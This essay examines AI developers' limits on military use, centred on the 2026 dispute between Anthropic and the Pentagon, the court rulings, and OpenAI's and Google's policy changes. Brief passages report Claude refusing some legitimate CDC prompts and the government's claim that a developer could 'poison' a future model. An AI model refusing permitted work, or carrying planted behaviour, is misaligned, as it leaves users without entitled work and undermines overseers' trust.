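Governments use export law to keep AI models from foreign armies. A developer that wants to limit what its own country's armed forces do with a model is in a weaker position, because the government regulates it, can punish it and may be a large customer. OpenAI and Google dropped written limits on military work, though no government had publicly ordered them to. Anthropic kept two limits, and in February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

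### OpenAI and Google rewrite their rules

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced its usage policies with a shorter version. The old version had listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among forbidden activities. The new one prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as one example, but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept, an American news site, reported the change two days later. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's mission was compatible with some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

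Under the new wording, an army could use ChatGPT to translate documents or plan supplies. Intelligence work was harder to classify, because finding and tracking a target are steps in the same kill chain as firing at it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

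In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's software to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. It promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

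On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of AI applications it would not pursue. The revised principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its AI with aims including "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google now decides how much oversight is appropriate, whereas employees could have cited the old list against a particular weapons contract.

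Both companies had made these promises to the public and not to a contracting party, so they could withdraw them whenever they liked.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Much of the public evidence about Anthropic's dispute comes from its lawsuits, especially the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025 through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for this work, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still forbade "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

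In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

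Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy records of people's movements without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of them into profiles that no team of analysts would have time to compile.

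WFMD, an American radio station, quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the two limits would hardly have restricted what the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The two sides were arguing about who would set the limits later, because "all lawful uses" would still permit much that Anthropic wanted to rule out. No American law bans autonomous weapons in general, and although a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

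### An ultimatum and its penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon shut a company out of sensitive purchases. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

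These threats do not fit together well, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon and told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". A formal designation followed on 3 March.

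Within days the State Department, the Treasury and several other agencies were removing Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth's order was so threatening mainly because it applied to customers other than the Pentagon. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full penalties could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

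On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but negotiations continued in private. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said "we are very close here".

### Claude in the Venezuela operation

TechSpot reports that the US military used Claude in the war with Iran and in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Court papers support part of this. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations, under a contract with one of the Pentagon's main contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to press reports in the court file, Anthropic had raised the Venezuela operation with the defence contractor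 Palantir.

It is therefore fairly well established that the military used Claude in operations through a contractor. The court papers do not reveal what Claude did. It might have summarised documents or helped to plan the raid, but nothing public suggests that it controlled a weapon.

The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic's question meant. Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The California district court found nothing in the government's papers to show whether the unnamed executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

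Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon was following its usage policy. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov. The system gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system cannot block anything. The company also cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has it. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

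So Anthropic knew much less about how the Pentagon used Claude than about how the Russian freelancers used it. It had found the freelancers' drone software by examining their accounts. If the Pentagon had broken one of the two limits, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a leak or the press. Its position was closer to that of Meta, which cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy of Llama, but Anthropic at least knew its customer and had agreed terms with it.

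### Two laws and two courts

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker. This is why Anthropic could win one case and lose the other within a month.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, as the appeals court read it |
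| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| What followed | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The government also conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity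 with the company.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation before it, contrasting the financial harm to "a single private company" with the risk of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its September ruling held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without a bad motive. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic has no remote "kill switch", it shapes Claude's behaviour in training, and the Pentagon will need new versions.

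Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive acts. On that reading, the law does not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

The two courts also gave different accounts of why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was responding to the rejection of a contract term it considered essential. Michael's memo supports both accounts, since he complains in it about Anthropic's terms and about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The refused term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it is a poor explanation for forbidding a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in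 its accounts department.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon and its contractors cannot build Claude into Pentagon systems. Other federal agencies still use Anthropic's products, including Fable and Mythos. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, predicted that the full court would take up the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits on military use, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

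### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. OpenAI said the contract allows its models to be used for "all lawful purposes" but not for domestic mass surveillance, or to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The company said these limits refer to the rules in force at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen them. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days earlier.

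OpenAI's terms look similar to Anthropic's but set a weaker limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to forbid lethal autonomous warfare even where it was legal, while OpenAI's contract forbids it only where existing law or policy does. The current directive allows some autonomous weapons after a senior review, so tying the contract to that version does not ban them.

On the other hand, OpenAI may have kept more practical control. It said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involve security-cleared staff. If this works as described, OpenAI could notice and block some forbidden uses, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". But he had just lost the work to a competitor, and outsiders cannot inspect a classified system to see who is right.

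### How a state can compel a supplier

A government's simplest power over a supplier is to stop buying from it, which requires no special law in the United States. The supply-chain statutes can also keep a company's products out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon. The export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models, also put pressure on the company, though officials gave a different reason for the order.

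The Defense Production Act is the main American law for compelling a company to supply something. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other work. Deliberately disobeying such an order is a crime. However, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were terms of this kind, since they had been in its Pentagon policy from the beginning.

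No court has decided whether the act can force a developer to supply a model on terms it has never offered. An order to retrain a model that refuses certain tasks would be even harder to justify, because the government would be demanding a new product. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the act by the time it announced the ban. It also argued that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability, but that the designation exceeded what the law allows.

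China's government has broader legal powers. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation requires companies to let the state requisition civilian resources, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. Neither law clearly obliges DeepSeek to adapt a model for an artillery unit in peacetime. The state may seldom need to compel companies, since it can use commercial incentives instead, as it has with Unitree.

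The greater difference is in what a company can do after it refuses. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won a court order in 17 days and could read internal memos about itself on a public docket. A Chinese developer would have little chance of doing the same against its defence ministry.

### The case for leaving it to governments

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The D.C. Circuit majority similarly concluded that in a republic "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a country could hardly defend itself if each of its suppliers imposed its own foreign policy. Amodei accepted the principle, writing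 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

This is a good argument against letting a company approve individual operations, but a less convincing reason for a company to sell its product for every lawful purpose. Voters cannot easily judge classified military uses of AI, and Congress has not passed a general law on autonomous weapons. Under "all lawful uses", the department that wants to use the model therefore largely decides how it may be used. Surveillance of Americans is especially awkward because officials can use it against the voters who are supposed to hold them to account.

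The argument also depends on the government being elected. A developer in China could not use it to justify working for the Chinese army, and an American company with customers in many countries has to decide which governments deserve this deference.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, makes a separate argument about reliability. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. SpaceX's restrictions on Ukraine's use of Starlink show that this can be a real problem. Built-in restrictions also stopped Claude more than once from doing tasks that government users wanted.

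In the best-documented example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a public health agency, found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its prompts. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. With Claude Gov, the military holds a fixed copy that Anthropic cannot switch off, and the Pentagon and its partners test each new version before using it. Testing might miss a subtle flaw, as it might with any company's model.

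Anthropic made one proposal that helps the Pentagon's case. Michael said that in December 2025 the company suggested officials could call it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's permission. Commanders could plan more easily around a fixed rule that they knew in advance.

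### The case for letting developers refuse

Developers know things about their models that a buyer may not. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits were based on an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not question its operational expertise. A developer who knows that a model can't do a military task reliably should say so, even if the military is the buyer.

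But Anthropic's technical knowledge supports a warning, or a limit that lasts until the model passes an agreed test, more than a permanent ban. The military knows more than Anthropic about combat and can run its own trials. As models improve, the technical objection to autonomous weapons will weaken, and a company that still objects will need another reason. Technical knowledge also has little to do with the surveillance limit, since Anthropic would object even more if Claude were very good at building profiles of Americans.

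A developer can also refuse simply because it does not want to take part. American law leaves companies largely free to turn down customers, and even Thayer accepts this. Anthropic, however, wanted to keep its Pentagon contract and attach conditions, which gives it some influence over what the military does. Such conditions are common in software licences, but the claim to set them is weaker than a right to be left alone. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have settled the matter without either side giving way.

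The fewer alternative suppliers a military has, the closer a developer's conditions come to a veto. If only one company could supply a vital model, its terms would bind the whole military. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors", and if that was true, Anthropic's conditions did not give it a veto.

### Does a refusal only move the contract?

The record so far mostly supports the claim that another company will take the work. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir and others continued it, and it grew into a major Pentagon system. Google later dropped the pledge it had made at the time. In 2026 OpenAI signed its agreement on the day the government banned Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was close to replacing Claude in classified work. A government lawyer gave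 30 September as the target, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

In the first section's formula, r (the share of blocked users who switch to a substitute) is therefore close to 1 for ordinary military work. The switch still took about seven months, even for a customer with an enormous budget. The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help while it was removing Claude. In April officials discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying it. They would have had less reason to use Mythos if every company's model were equally good.

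Nobody outside the government can estimate r for the two uses that Anthropic refused. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to run a fully autonomous weapon. The refusal may have prevented nothing because the Pentagon had no such plans, or it may have made officials and competitors more careful. OpenAI might not have published any limits on these two uses if Anthropic had not just made them front-page news.

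The claim is also a better answer to refusals meant to prevent harm than to refusals based on conscience. A company that says it is preventing harm has to consider whether a competitor will cause the same harm next month. But someone whose conscience forbids helping to build a weapon does not have to show that nobody else will build it.

Punishing a developer for refusing military use makes it more likely that another will take its place. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes the same argument in its request for a rehearing. Another company that shares Anthropic's concerns now has a strong reason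 not to voice them.

Companies could reduce r by refusing together, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But their employers stood to win competing contracts. Even if every developer of a leading closed model refused, the Pentagon could run a somewhat weaker open-weight model. Under the usage policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, users need only obey the law, which is the term the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic.
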